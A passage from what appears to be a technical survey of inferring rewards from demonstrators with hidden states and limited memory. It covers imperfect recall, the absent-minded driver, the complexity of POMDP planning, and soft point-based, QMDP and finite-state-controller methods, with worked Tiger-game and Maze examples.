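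The opposite problem is that too many weights can fit the record. If the learner counts only whether action 2 is right, and that action is right half the time, every θ between −2 and 2 fits, because the random policy is best for all of them. If the demonstrator remembered the bit, only θ = 0 would fit.

A weaker version of the exponential rule still holds. At the best policy, each action's probability is exponential in its value, given the rest of the policy. At θ = 3, however, three policies satisfy this rule in the original game, and one of them, the random policy, isn't even a local maximum.

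Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for ordinary reward without entropy in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. Suppose a forgetful player forms beliefs in one standard way and reconsiders one action at a time. The policies at which they stop are exactly those that satisfy the first-order conditions, and these policies needn't be the best. The paper also shows that finding the best policy is NP-hard even in games four moves deep with two actions per decision, whereas with perfect recall it takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree. A forgetful player's expected reward is a polynomial in their action probabilities, such as pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) shows that one-player games can represent any polynomial.

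### Forgetting between decisions

An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem, with nodes for chance events, decisions and rewards. An arrow from one node into a decision means the decision-maker knows that node's value when choosing. In an ordinary influence diagram, the decision-maker never forgets earlier observations or choices. Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001) drop this requirement in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*. In their limited-memory influence diagrams, the decision-maker knows only the values of nodes with arrows into the current decision.

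Their example is a breeder who raises a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy or 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and the breeder decides whether to pay 100 kroner for an injection. The test detects 80% of sick pigs and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. A breeder who keeps full records can expect to earn 729 kroner, compared with 727 for one who knows only the pig's age and the latest test result.

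Forgetting leaves this breeder almost no worse off, but it changes the breeder's behaviour. Neither breeder treats in the first month. In the second month, the forgetful breeder treats any pig that tests positive, while the breeder with records treats a pig only if both tests were positive. A learner who assumed full records would interpret some of the forgetful breeder's injections as mistakes, or as a sign that the breeder cared less about the cost of injections.

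Lauritzen and Nilsson find a policy for the forgetful breeder by improving one decision at a time while holding the others fixed. They start from random treatment, and the expected earnings rise from 644 to 667, then 690, then 727. This procedure guarantees only a policy that no change to a single decision can improve, but the breeder has just 64 deterministic policies, and checking them all confirms that 727 is the best.

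Some problems with a forgetful decision-maker can still be solved backwards. Lauritzen and Nilsson give a test, based only on the arrows, that identifies decisions whose best policy is the same whatever the decision-maker does at the other decisions. A planner can settle such a decision, treat it as a chance event, and then test the remaining ones. If every decision can be settled this way, the result is optimal. This is always possible when the decision-maker forgets nothing. It is also possible for a breeder who remembers the previous month's test and treatment and knows whether the pig was ill that month. That breeder earns 732, which is an upper bound on what the forgetful breeder could earn.

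The forgotten-bit example fails the test because the best policy for each action depends on the policy for the other. Lauritzen and Nilsson's result also covers only ordinary reward. Causal entropy adds a term at each decision that depends on what the demonstrator knows at the time, so a learner would have to add these terms to the diagram as rewards before applying the test.

When the test fails, the problem can still be hard when the diagram is simple. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) shows that finding the best policy is NP-hard even if the diagram is close to a tree and each variable has few possible values, although good approximations are feasible in such cases.

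### Forgetting whether a decision has already happened

The pig breeder forgets old test results but always knows which month it is. Piccione and Rubinstein study a more severe kind of forgetting, which they call absentmindedness. A driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at each one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed another.

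A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p)

which is highest at p = ⅔, where it is 4/3. Random choice is therefore useful in itself. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that without absentmindedness some deterministic plan always earns as much as any random one. Expected reward is then linear in the action probabilities at each information set, whereas here the same probability appears twice and gives p².

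Suppose a learner watches this driver, who leaves at each exit a third of the time, and assumes the driver knows which exit it is. At the second exit the driver chooses the motel twice as often as home, so at λ = 1 the learner infers that the motel is worth log 2, or 0.69, more than home. The soft value of reaching the second exit is then log 3 above home. At the first exit the driver also continues twice as often as they leave, so the learner infers that the disastrous area is worth log 3 − log 2, or 0.41, more than home. The learner concludes that the driver likes the motel best and home least.

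A learner who knows that the driver is absentminded must still decide how the driver reasons. The best plan made in advance is to exit with probability ⅓. On reaching an exit, a driver with this plan should think there is a 60% chance that it is the first. If the driver then chooses a new probability for this exit and any later one, they prefer to exit with probability ⅔, although they have learned nothing unexpected. A driver who reconsiders in this way will keep their plan only if it is to exit with probability 5/9.

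Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit controls only the action there and must take the action at the other exit as given. Exiting and continuing are then both worth 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the original plan. Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) argues that decision problems should be written so that no information set contains two decisions on the same path. Piccione and Rubinstein reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that neither view is the only reasonable one.

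The choice between these views changes the reward a learner infers. Suppose the disastrous area is worth 0, the motel is worth 1, and a driver with no other randomness exits a third of the time. Home is worth 4 if the driver follows the best advance plan, but 2 if the driver chooses a new probability for all exits each time.

### People do forget

People don't have perfect recall, which is an obvious objection to requiring it. Tewolde and colleagues note that models of human behaviour usually assume it anyway, partly because it is hard to predict what a person will remember. The assumption can badly distort the inferred reward. For example, a learner might assume that the demonstrator with θ = 3, who usually copies the bit, also remembers it. This learner gives a weight of 1.9 to getting action 2 right and 2.6 to making action 1 equal the bit, so copying the bit, which the demonstrator does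 as a reminder, appears to be their main goal.

Forgetting harms predictions less. A forgetful demonstrator's actions still depend only on things in the history, so the worst-case guarantee for the model with full recall covers their behaviour. In this example, that model's average log loss is 0.64 per game, compared with 0.51 for someone who knows the demonstrator's true policy. The model doesn't capture the link between the two actions, where a wrong note causes a wrong answer. If the goal is only to predict behaviour, ignoring forgetting may be reasonable.

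A learner who wants the reward can model the memory limit explicitly, by specifying what the demonstrator still knows at each decision and allowing only policies based on that knowledge. This works well for the forgotten bit, where the first-order conditions give θ = 3 exactly with p = q = 0.93. But the problem is no longer convex, so the learner has to try several starting points, can't be sure of having found the best policy, and may find that no weights make the recorded behaviour optimal.

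This drawback is easier to justify when the learner knows what the demonstrator forgets. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that takes over when a human driver makes a serious error but isn't allowed to store information about the driver, so its designers know exactly what it can't remember. A memory model may be unnecessary for the mechanic, because a job sheet that lists every test and repair restores perfect recall if the mechanic reads it.

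If the demonstrator is an ordinary person who keeps no written record, the learner has to infer both the person's memory limit and the reward from the same actions, much as it does when the demonstrator's internal model is mistaken. It can estimate the memory limit, for instance, by fitting a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory states.

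## How hard the computation is, and planners that approximate it

If the demonstrator has perfect recall, the learner's problem is convex, but each gradient step can still take a great deal of computation. At each step, the learner has to solve the forward problem, which means working through the whole recursion for soft values again to find the behaviour that the current weights predict.

In a Tiger game with ten decisions, there is one possible history before the first decision, 6 before the second, 36 before the third, and so on. That makes

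1 + 6 + 6² + … + 6⁹ = 12,093,235

points at which the learner needs a set of action probabilities. Merging the histories that lead to the same belief reduces the number to 100, because at decision number t the lead of left growls over right growls can take only 2t − 1 values.

The Tiger game can be reduced so much because it has two hidden states and only one kind of evidence. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no method can reduce every POMDP this much.

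### The cost of planning with hidden states

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the states are hidden. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. A fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, which hardly anyone expects. When the states are visible, planning takes polynomial time.

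A proof in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) illustrates where the difficulty comes from. It starts with a logical formula whose variables are set in turn, some by a player and the rest by coin tosses. The player tries to make the formula true. It is already PSPACE-hard to distinguish formulas for which the player can nearly always succeed from those for which the player hardly ever can.

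The POMDP built from this formula has too few states to store every variable's value, so it checks only one variable per round. Chance picks that variable at the start of the round, and the player isn't told which it is. Once all the variables have values, the player has to state them again as the game goes through the formula clause by clause. A player who changes the value of the checked variable earns nothing for the rest of the game. Since any variable could be the one checked, the player has to remember every value, and a good plan for the POMDP is also a good strategy for the formula.

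Repeating the round many times keeps the player from gaining by cheating. With n variables and 8n rounds, one choice of the constants in the proof gives a best total reward above 6n if the player can win the formula game, and at most 4n otherwise. Lusena and colleagues increase the ratio between the two totals to prove that, unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can get within any fixed percentage of the best value.

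The policy itself may be too large to write down. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) shows that, under standard assumptions, even near-optimal policies can lack a reasonably short description. Even when a short description exists, the learner also needs the feature totals that the policy produces. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that computing a short policy's expected reward exactly is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. This obstacle is much less serious in practice, because the learner can average the results of a few thousand simulated runs.

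*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that when there is no last decision, it is undecidable whether some policy earns more than a given amount, with or without discounting. A learner that discounts can still approximate the optimal value as closely as it likes by ignoring everything after a distant enough step. The undecidable cases are those where the optimal value may be arbitrarily close to the given amount.

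### Whether softening helps

Soft values change smoothly with the belief, but at low temperatures this doesn't make them easier to compute than ordinary optimal values. Over T decisions, the soft value exceeds the optimal value V* by at most λT log|A|, as shown earlier. Suppose every reward is a whole number and every probability is a binary fraction with a limited number of digits. V* is then a multiple of some small number δ, because it is a sum of products of these numbers. If λT log|A| is less than δ, rounding the soft value down to the nearest multiple of δ gives V* exactly. A fast method for computing soft values at this temperature would therefore also solve ordinary POMDPs quickly.

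That temperature is very low, since δ shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The formula game gives a stronger result. Its two possible answers are at least 2n apart, so the soft value separates them whenever λT log 2 is less than 2n. If each round has at most ℓ decisions, T is at most 8nℓ, and any temperature below about 0.36/ℓ is low enough. The result also holds with the temperature fixed at 1, because multiplying every reward by 3ℓ has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 3ℓ.

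The hardness of ordinary planning and the separation between the two answers are published theorems. Those theorems don't cover soft values, but the extension to soft values follows from them and the bound on the gap, with no further assumptions.

The same argument doesn't extend undecidability to discounted soft values, because it requires a known minimum gap between the values in yes and no cases. The undecidable problem has no such gap. If it did, a program could approximate the value closely enough to decide which case holds.

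High temperatures are easier. Let p be any policy and P the exact soft policy. Applying the earlier comparison of action probabilities at every decision gives

soft value lost by using p = λ · E_p[ Σ_t Σ_a p(a | h_t) log( p(a | h_t) / P_t(a | h_t) ) ]

Now let p choose uniformly at random. No policy has more entropy, so p can only lose soft value by earning less reward than the best policy. If that difference in reward is R, the expected sum on the right is at most R/λ. When λ is much larger than R, the model therefore predicts almost exactly random choice, and the forward problem is trivial, but the demonstrator's behaviour then provides almost no information about the reward. Neither argument covers the range of temperatures between the two extremes, which is wider for longer games.

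The formula also shows how accurate an approximate planner has to be. If its policy falls short of the optimal soft value by ε, its predicted feature totals are wrong by at most √(ε/(2λ)) times the range of possible totals. A loss of 0.02 allows an error of up to 10% of that range at λ = 1, and about 32% at λ = 0.1. A planner that is accurate enough for acting may therefore be too inaccurate for inference, especially when the demonstrator makes few mistakes (small λ).

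### When observations are informative

The worst cases depend on observations that reveal very little. Golowich and colleagues rule these out with a condition called observability. For any two beliefs, the probabilities of the next observation must differ by at least a fraction η of the difference between the beliefs. The difference between beliefs is the sum of absolute differences over states, and the difference between observation probabilities is the same sum over observations. The condition does not restrict how the world changes. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has η = ½.

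Under this condition, old evidence soon has little effect on a planner's belief. Suppose one planner starts with the right belief and another with a uniform one, and both then see the same actions and observations. The expected difference between their beliefs after t steps is at most (1 − η⁴)^t times the number of states. A planner can therefore use only a short window of recent events. For a fixed η, the running time is quasipolynomial, meaning the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Golowich and colleagues also show that, even under this condition, no planner can run in polynomial time if a widely held assumption about how hard logic puzzles are is true.

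These results describe how the computation grows, and the amount needed to guarantee a small difference can be enormous. If a Tiger player hears an 85% reliable growl after every action, then η = 0.7, and guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.01 requires a window of 20 steps. There are 6²⁰, or nearly four quadrillion, possible windows of that length.

The real Tiger game fails the condition because the two possible observations after opening a door are equally likely whatever the state, so η is zero. The game does meet a newer condition from *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026), which requires only a decoder that guesses the state from a single observation and is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state. After a growl, the obvious decoder for the Tiger game is right 85% of the time. After a door opens, a random guess is right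 half the time, so ρ = ½.

If a recent guess were known to be right, the planner could start from that state and ignore everything earlier. No guess can be confirmed, but over about log(1/δ)/ρ steps at least one is right with probability 1 − δ. The planner keeps the recent actions, observations and guesses, and a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. This summary approximates the belief even if the belief depends on the distant past. Dobson and colleagues prove that planning takes quasipolynomial time for any fixed ρ, and that every observable POMDP is also decodable. A linear programme finds the best ρ quickly, but finding the best η is NP-hard.

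Decodability doesn't help much with the mechanic's problem. The decoder's chances of success, summed over all the states, can't exceed the number of possible observations, because the probabilities of its guesses for each observation sum to 1. A car with ten parts that fail independently has 1,024 states, and a test of one part has two results, so ρ is at most 2/1,024. The bound on the running time has 1/ρ in the exponent, so it is too large to be useful here.

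Neither paper covers soft values, since both planners maximise expected reward alone. The proofs would probably extend, because they replace the exact belief with an approximate one and then work backwards, and a soft backup doesn't magnify errors any more than an ordinary one does. Causal entropy would raise the largest possible bonus per step by λ log|A|. But someone would still have to write out the proof and check that it allows rewards that depend on the hidden state, because Dobson and colleagues let rewards depend only on observations.

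### Point-based soft value iteration

Practical planners give up guarantees for all beliefs and concentrate on those that the demonstrator might reach. Point-based value iteration is a standard method of this kind, and Delecki and colleagues adapted it to soft values. For each action it stores a set of vectors Γ_a, with one entry per hidden state, and estimates the Q-value by the highest of them:

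Q(b, a) = max over α in Γ_a of Σ_s b(s) α(s)

The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Start with the demonstrator's initial belief, and with vectors low enough to underestimate every Q-value.
2. Take a stored belief b, an action a and an observation o, and compute the next belief b′ by Bayes' rule. For each action a′ that could follow, find the vector α_a′ that is highest at b′.
3. Average these vectors using the model's choice probabilities at b′, which gives β_o(s′) = Σ_a′ P(a′ | b′) α_a′(s′).
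4. Carry the result back one step and add the new vector to Γ_a: α(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_o P(o | s′, a) β_o(s′).
5. After doing this for every stored belief and action, discard vectors that are never the highest. Then look one step ahead from each stored belief, add the new belief farthest from those already stored, and repeat.

The final policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/λ). Each pass adds one vector per action for each stored belief, so 50 beliefs and three actions give 150 new vectors. In the Tiger game, an exact planner for ordinary rewards would have to consider 3 × 150² = 67,500 candidates if it already had 150 vectors.

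### A missing entropy term

Step 3 contains a mistake. In ordinary planning, the highest vector at b′ gives both the height and the slope of the value function there. The soft value has a curved graph, and the averaged vector β_o gives the slope of its tangent but not the height. At b′ itself,

Σ_s′ b′(s′) β_o(s′) = Σ_a′ P(a′ | b′) Q(b′, a′) = V(b′) − λH(b′)

where H(b′) is the entropy of the choice at b′. The vector is therefore too low by λH(b′), and the pseudocode that Delecki and colleagues give has the same omission. Adding λH(b′) to every entry of β_o corrects it, because the entries of a belief sum to 1.

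Consider the two-decision Tiger game, again with λ = 1 and rewards a tenth of their usual size. After one growl and with one decision left, the soft value is 0.36, but the averaged vector gives −0.30. The value of listening first therefore falls from 0.26 to −0.40. The probability of listening first falls only from 0.984 to 0.974, because opening a door at once is still much worse. For a player who has heard one growl and has two decisions left, it falls further, from 0.80 to 0.73. Listening leaves more reasonable options open than opening a door does, so it loses more value when the planner leaves out the entropy of later choices. A learner using this planner would tend to compensate by inferring too small a penalty for listening.

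In this game, the uncorrected values are the reward the player can expect, allowing for later slips but adding no bonus for later randomness. That is a reasonable model of a person, but it isn't the maximum causal entropy model, and the convergence proof for endless games no longer applies. If two actions have Q-values 2.4λ apart, raising the higher one by d and lowering the other by d raises their probability-weighted average by about 1.2d. A discount factor of 0.95 doesn't bring that below d, so the update isn't a contraction. The algorithm may still converge, because it keeps its highest vectors and its estimates never fall.

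### Robustness and goal inference

Delecki and colleagues tested their planner on POMDPs that differed from the ones it had planned for. In the Tiger game, it planned for hearing that was 85% accurate. The table shows how much more reward it collected than ordinary point-based planning in 100-step games, at the best of 30 temperatures.

| True accuracy of hearing | Gain in average discounted reward |
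|---|---|
| 60% | 22.6 |
| 70% | 11.8 |
| 90% | 0 |

The gains came at temperatures around 1 on the scale of the original rewards. The ordinary planner opens a door at a lead of two growls, but with 60% accurate hearing this lead makes the player only 69% sure, and opening the door earns −24 on average. In the original model, with a discount factor of 0.95, another listen at that point is worth only 0.7 less than opening. A soft policy at λ = 1 therefore often waits for more evidence, which is the right response to poor hearing but has no such benefit if the hearing is better than expected.

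The other test was a grid world with a short route past some traps and a longer, safer one. Reaching the goal was worth 1 and falling into a trap −1. Both planners assumed that moves always succeed. When moves failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, the soft planner earned up to 0.03, 0.09 and 0.06 more than the other planner, respectively. Its random choices sometimes took it along the safe route. The figures for both tests are for the temperature that performed best, so someone choosing a temperature in advance could expect smaller gains.

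For inference, Delecki and colleagues avoid most of the cost of the forward problem by considering only two possible goals. They compute a policy for each goal, follow the demonstrator's belief through the record, and score each goal G by

Π_t P_G(a_t | b_t)

This requires solving the forward problem twice, regardless of the number of records. The method was better at telling careless pedestrians from careful ones than a method based on ordinary values. If the program follows the published pseudocode, that advantage didn't come from rewarding the entropy of future choices, and more likely came from planning for later slips.

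### Assuming the state is about to appear

A cheaper approximation, called QMDP, assumes that the demonstrator will see the state after the next action. Park, Shin and Yang studied its soft version. It needs only one number for each state and action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · λ log Σ_a′ exp( Q(s′, a′) / λ )

Q(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) Q(s, a)

The first line is the model with visible states, and the second averages it over the belief.

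In the Tiger game, only immediate rewards then affect the choice, as in the model of a player who can see the tiger, so the modelled player behaves at every decision as if it were the last. Here are the three methods in the two-decision game:

| Method | Soft value at the start | Chance of listening first | Chance of listening after one growl, with two decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact soft values | 0.27 | 0.984 | 0.80 |
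| Point-based, without the missing entropy | −0.38 | 0.974 | 0.73 |
| Soft QMDP | 1.21 | 0.976 | 0.63 |

Soft QMDP still predicts that the player usually listens, but only because listening is much less bad than guessing. As λ falls to zero, it finds the best rule for the standard game, which is to wait for a lead of two. But with 65% accurate hearing, it opens a door at a lead of four, which is too early.

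QMDP fails completely if the rules also let the player do nothing for a turn without a penalty. An optimal player with plenty of time still listens, because about 2.7 listens lead to an opening with an average reward of 6.7. QMDP treats doing nothing as equally informative and free of the penalty for listening, so at a low temperature it predicts that the player will wait forever. A learner who used QMDP on a record of someone listening would have to conclude that the player enjoys listening, just as the learner who assumed that the player could see the tiger did.

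### Neural networks and language models as planners

Updating the belief usually takes less computation than planning. When the number of states S is moderate, one Bayesian update takes roughly S² multiplications, while planning has to account for every belief that might follow. Some recent planners therefore compute the belief exactly and use a trained model to choose the action.

Koutas and colleagues trained neural networks in this way. Training and testing one network took about five minutes for the Tiger game and an hour for a harder problem in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. If each gradient step required a new network, 500 steps would take nearly two days for the Tiger game and three weeks for the rock problem. Starting each network from the previous one should save much of this time, since the reward weights change only a little between steps.

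Networks also have trouble with beliefs they haven't been trained on. When Koutas and colleagues trained networks on a player with perfect hearing, the player was always either completely unsure where the tiger was or certain. The networks therefore had no examples of how sure a player should be before opening a door. A learner that is also estimating the demonstrator's hearing would have this problem whenever its estimate changed, because each new estimate produces a different set of beliefs.

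*Belief-State Engine* uses a language model to choose actions. A separate program computes the belief, and the language model receives only that belief, not the log of past actions and observations. Given the log, a language model may act differently after two histories that support the same belief, just because the wording or order differs. In the Tiger game and a simulated computer attack, replacing the log with the belief improved both the rewards and the consistency of the decisions.

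That makes the language model's policy a function of the belief, as the maximum causal entropy model requires, but it doesn't make the policy's action probabilities proportional to exp(Q/λ) for any known reward, so a learner couldn't change θ and get the new prediction from the language model. Both planners also optimize ordinary reward, so using either for the forward problem would require adding the entropy term and checking the results against exact soft values on small games.

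Without a model of how the environment works, a network has to learn its own summary of the history. That summary may be enough for acting well, but inferring the demonstrator's reward also requires it to match what the demonstrator knew. If the network tracks more or less information than the demonstrator did, some of the demonstrator's choices will be explained by the wrong reward.

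## Demonstrators with limited memory

A learner can model the demonstrator's memory explicitly instead of guessing at a neural network's summary of the history. A finite-state controller does this with a fixed number of memory states, k, and two rules. The first rule gives the probability of each action, given the memory state and the latest observation. The second gives the probability of each next memory state, given the current memory state, the latest observation and the action just taken. If k = 1, the controller is a memoryless policy σ(a | o), which depends only on the latest observation.

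A controller with four memory states can follow the best rule for the standard Tiger game. Three states record whether there have been one more growl from the left, one more from the right, or equal numbers from each. The fourth records that a new game has just begun, so the latest sound carries no information. If the latest growl gives one side a lead of two, the controller opens the door on the opposite side.

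A memoryless player can act only on the latest growl. Opening a door after a single growl loses 6.5 on average, and listening loses 1, so the best memoryless policy is to listen forever.

### Memory as part of the state

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, show how to turn any controller into a memoryless policy on a larger POMDP. Each new state is a pair (s, n), where n is the memory state. Each new observation is a pair (o, n), so the decision-maker always sees their own memory. Each new action is a pair (a, m), which means "do a and set the memory to m":

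P( (s′, n′) | (s, n), (a, m) ) = P(s′ | s, a) if n′ = m, and 0 otherwise

A memoryless policy for this larger problem chooses a and m together from o and n, which is all the controller's two rules do. Any method for finding memoryless policies can therefore also find controllers, but it has to solve a larger problem. For example, the Tiger game with four memory states becomes a problem with 8 states and 12 actions.

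The causal entropy should count only the randomness in the action a. Also counting the randomness in the memory state m would reward the demonstrator for updating their memory at random.

### How hard the best memoryless policy is to find

Littman proved in 1994 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a deterministic memoryless policy can achieve a given expected reward. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) extended this hardness result to policies that may randomise in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*. Their case is more relevant here because randomising can help a forgetful player, as in the absent-minded driver problem.

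Their proof uses a player who sees and remembers nothing and draws every action from the same distribution. The actions are the nodes of a network where each node has three neighbours, and the player is penalized for repeating the previous action or choosing one of its neighbours. If the network is the corners and edges of a cube, a player who chooses among all eight corners with equal probability is penalized half the time. Choosing with equal probability among four corners, no two of which share an edge, reduces this to a quarter of the time, the lowest rate any distribution can achieve.

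In general, the lowest possible rate is one divided by the size of the largest set of nodes in which no two are connected. Finding that size is NP-hard. In any such network with more than four nodes, a player who could see the previous action would always avoid the penalty, so the difficulty comes entirely from what the player can't see or remember.

Vlassis and colleagues also prove that the problem is in PSPACE and is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. When they wrote, nobody had shown that even this comparison was in NP. A closely related problem is deciding whether a controller of a given size can reach a target with at least a given probability. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) later showed that this is exactly as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables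 has a real root.

These theorems concern ordinary reward, but the proof about networks also covers soft values at low temperatures. With n nodes, the penalty rates for two different set sizes differ by more than 1/n². At temperature λ, entropy changes the average score per step by at most λ log n, so we can still work out the size of the set from the soft value if λ is below 1/(n² log n).

### Counting visits

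Djeumou and colleagues settle for a policy that is only locally optimal. Their unknowns are discounted visit counts: μ(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, and ν(s, a) is the expected number of times that the demonstrator takes action a there, with later visits counting for less. The expected feature totals are then Σ ν(s, a) f(s, a), which is linear. The counts must add up, so that Σ_a ν(s, a) = μ(s), and they must satisfy a flow constraint:

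μ(s) = P_1(s) + γ Σ_s′ Σ_a P(s | s′, a) ν(s′, a)

Here P_1(s) is the probability of starting in s. The equation requires every visit to a state to be either a start or an arrival from somewhere else. If the demonstrator saw the state, there would be no further constraints, and the problem would be convex. For a memoryless demonstrator, the counts must also come from a policy that treats states alike when they look alike:

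ν(s, a) = μ(s) Σ_o P(o | s) σ(a | o)

This constraint multiplies two unknowns, μ and σ, which makes the problem nonconvex. Forgetting also caused nonconvexity earlier, in the products of action probabilities.

### One linear programme after another

The method replaces each product with a linear approximation around the current policy, solves the resulting linear programme, and repeats. The absent-minded driver problem, without entropy or discounting, is small enough to follow by hand.

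The driver continues with probability p at each exit, and the payoff is 4p − 3p². The p² term is the chance of reaching the second exit multiplied by the chance of continuing there. Around a current value p̂, the approximation replaces p² with 2p̂p − p̂². At p̂ = 0.5 the approximate payoff is p + 0.75, so the linear programme would choose p = 1 and predict a payoff of 1.75. The true payoff at p = 1 is 1, below the 1.25 at p = 0.5.

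A trust region prevents such leaps by limiting how much each action's probability can change in one round. In the table, the limit is a factor of 1.2.

| Round | Proposed p | Predicted payoff | True payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | | 1.250 | |
| 1 | 0.583 | 1.333 | 1.313 | accepted |
| 2 | 0.653 | 1.347 | 1.333 | accepted |
| 3 | 0.711 | 1.338 | 1.328 | rejected |

The last two columns show the verification step, which Djeumou and colleagues added to earlier schemes of this kind. For each proposed policy, this step solves the flow equations exactly to find the visit counts the policy produces. If the true objective has improved, the method widens the trust region. Otherwise, it returns to the previous policy and narrows the region. Without this check, each round would start from visit counts that no policy produces, and the errors could build up.

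The approximation can also produce impossible values. At p = 0.1, the first round's approximation gives −0.15 as the number of times the driver continues at the second exit. Slack variables let the linear programme violate the approximate constraint, with a large penalty, so that it always has a solution.

For fixed weights, the verification step ensures that the objective never falls. Djeumou and colleagues rely on a result by Mao and colleagues to claim that the policies converge to a local optimum. That optimum may be poor, depending on where the search starts. The method starts from the uniformly random policy. In the forgotten-bit example at θ = 3, small changes to this policy have no first-order effect on the objective, so all nearby policies score equally in the linear programme, and the search moves away only if the solver happens to break the tie in a useful direction.

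After each planning run, the learner updates the reward weights as usual, but the update follows the correct gradient only if the planner has found the best policy for the current weights. If the planner has found only a local optimum, the learner may be adjusting the weights to compensate for the planner's failure.

### Entropy that depends on the hidden state

The method's causal entropy, in terms of visit counts, is −Σ ν(s, a) log( ν(s, a)/μ(s) ). This is conveniently concave, but it is H(A || S) instead of H(A || O).

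The effect on the inferred reward can be large. Take the version of the Tiger game in which the player hears one growl and must then open a door. Let Δ be the difference between the rewards for the prize and the tiger, let q be the probability that the player trusts the growl, and set λ = 1. The player finds the prize with probability w = 0.15 + 0.7q. The two entropies give different rules:

with H(A || O): log( q / (1 − q) ) = 0.7Δ

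with H(A || S): log( w / (1 − w) ) = Δ, or q = 1 if Δ is above about 1.73

At Δ = 1.73, the first model predicts that the player trusts the growl 77% of the time, while the second predicts that they always do. Poor hearing already makes the player's actions look random to someone who knows where the tiger is, so the second model can explain them without assuming that the player also makes mistakes.

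Suppose a learner observes a player trusting the growl 77% of the time. It infers Δ = 1.73 if it uses H(A || O), but only 0.80 if it uses H(A || S). The second estimate of what the player has at stake is lower because, under H(A || S), a player with Δ = 1.73 would trust the growl almost every time.

A learner could instead use the entropy of each action given what the controller has to go on:

−Σ_s μ(s) Σ_o P(o | s) Σ_a σ(a | o) log σ(a | o)

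This isn't jointly concave in the unknowns, but the planner already linearizes its objective in every round, and the verification step would still reject any change that made things worse. Djeumou and colleagues use only the state-based version.

### Telling the learner what the task is

Someone who records a demonstration often knows part of the goal. Djeumou and colleagues express this knowledge in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In one example, a driver must reach a place and return home without leaving the road. A reward that depends only on the current state can't capture this, because whether the driver should be heading home depends on where they have been.

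A standard construction translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of how much of the task is done. The learner adds the automaton's position to the state. It then finds the set T of states from which the task is certain to be fulfilled, so the probability of success is the probability of reaching T. To compute this, the learner needs a second set of visit counts, without discounting, which stop when a run enters T. Each run can enter T only once, so these counts add up to a probability:

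Σ_{s in T} μ_task(s) + shortfall ≥ 0.9

The 0.9 is the success rate required in the Maze problem described below. The shortfall is another slack variable, and in the experiments the objective subtracts 10 times its value. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time is therefore penalized by only 1. The specification is a strong preference that the final policy may still fail to meet.

The specification also changes the meaning of the inferred weights. Like any constraint, it has a multiplier, which acts as an extra reward for completing the task. Predicted behaviour depends on the sum of this reward and θ·f, so θ captures only the part of the demonstrator's motive that the specification leaves unexplained. For example, if a learner modelling a mechanic includes the specification that the car must eventually start, it may infer that the mechanic places no value on a working car.

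### Planning with and without memory

The main test problem, Maze, has 14 cells. The agent sees only which sides of its cell have walls, and six of the corridor cells look the same. Moves slip 10% of the time. The agent has to reach an exit quickly and stay out of the traps.

Djeumou and colleagues first gave their planner the true reward and measured the return, or total reward, of its policies. The return was 39.24 without memory, 44.98 with 3 memory states, and 46.32 with 10. SARSOP, a belief-based planner that concentrates on the beliefs a good policy would reach, achieved 47.83. Three memory states therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the memoryless policy and SARSOP, and ten closed about four fifths.

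The first version of this work, *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021), reports running times with a one-hour limit. In Rocks, a robot has to collect a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones. In Avoid, it has to stay out of sight of two patrols, and in Evade, it has to get past a faster opponent.

| Problem | States | Linear programmes, no memory | SARSOP |
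|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 17 | 39.24 in 0.1 s | 47.83 in 0.24 s |
| Rocks | 550 | 19.68 in 12 s | 19.83 in 0.05 s |
| Avoid | 2,241 | 9.86 in 15 s | 9.86 in 210 s |
| Evade | 2,081 | 96.79 in 26 s | 95.28 in 3,600 s |
| Evade, larger | 36,361 | 94.97 in 3,600 s | no policy in 3,600 s |

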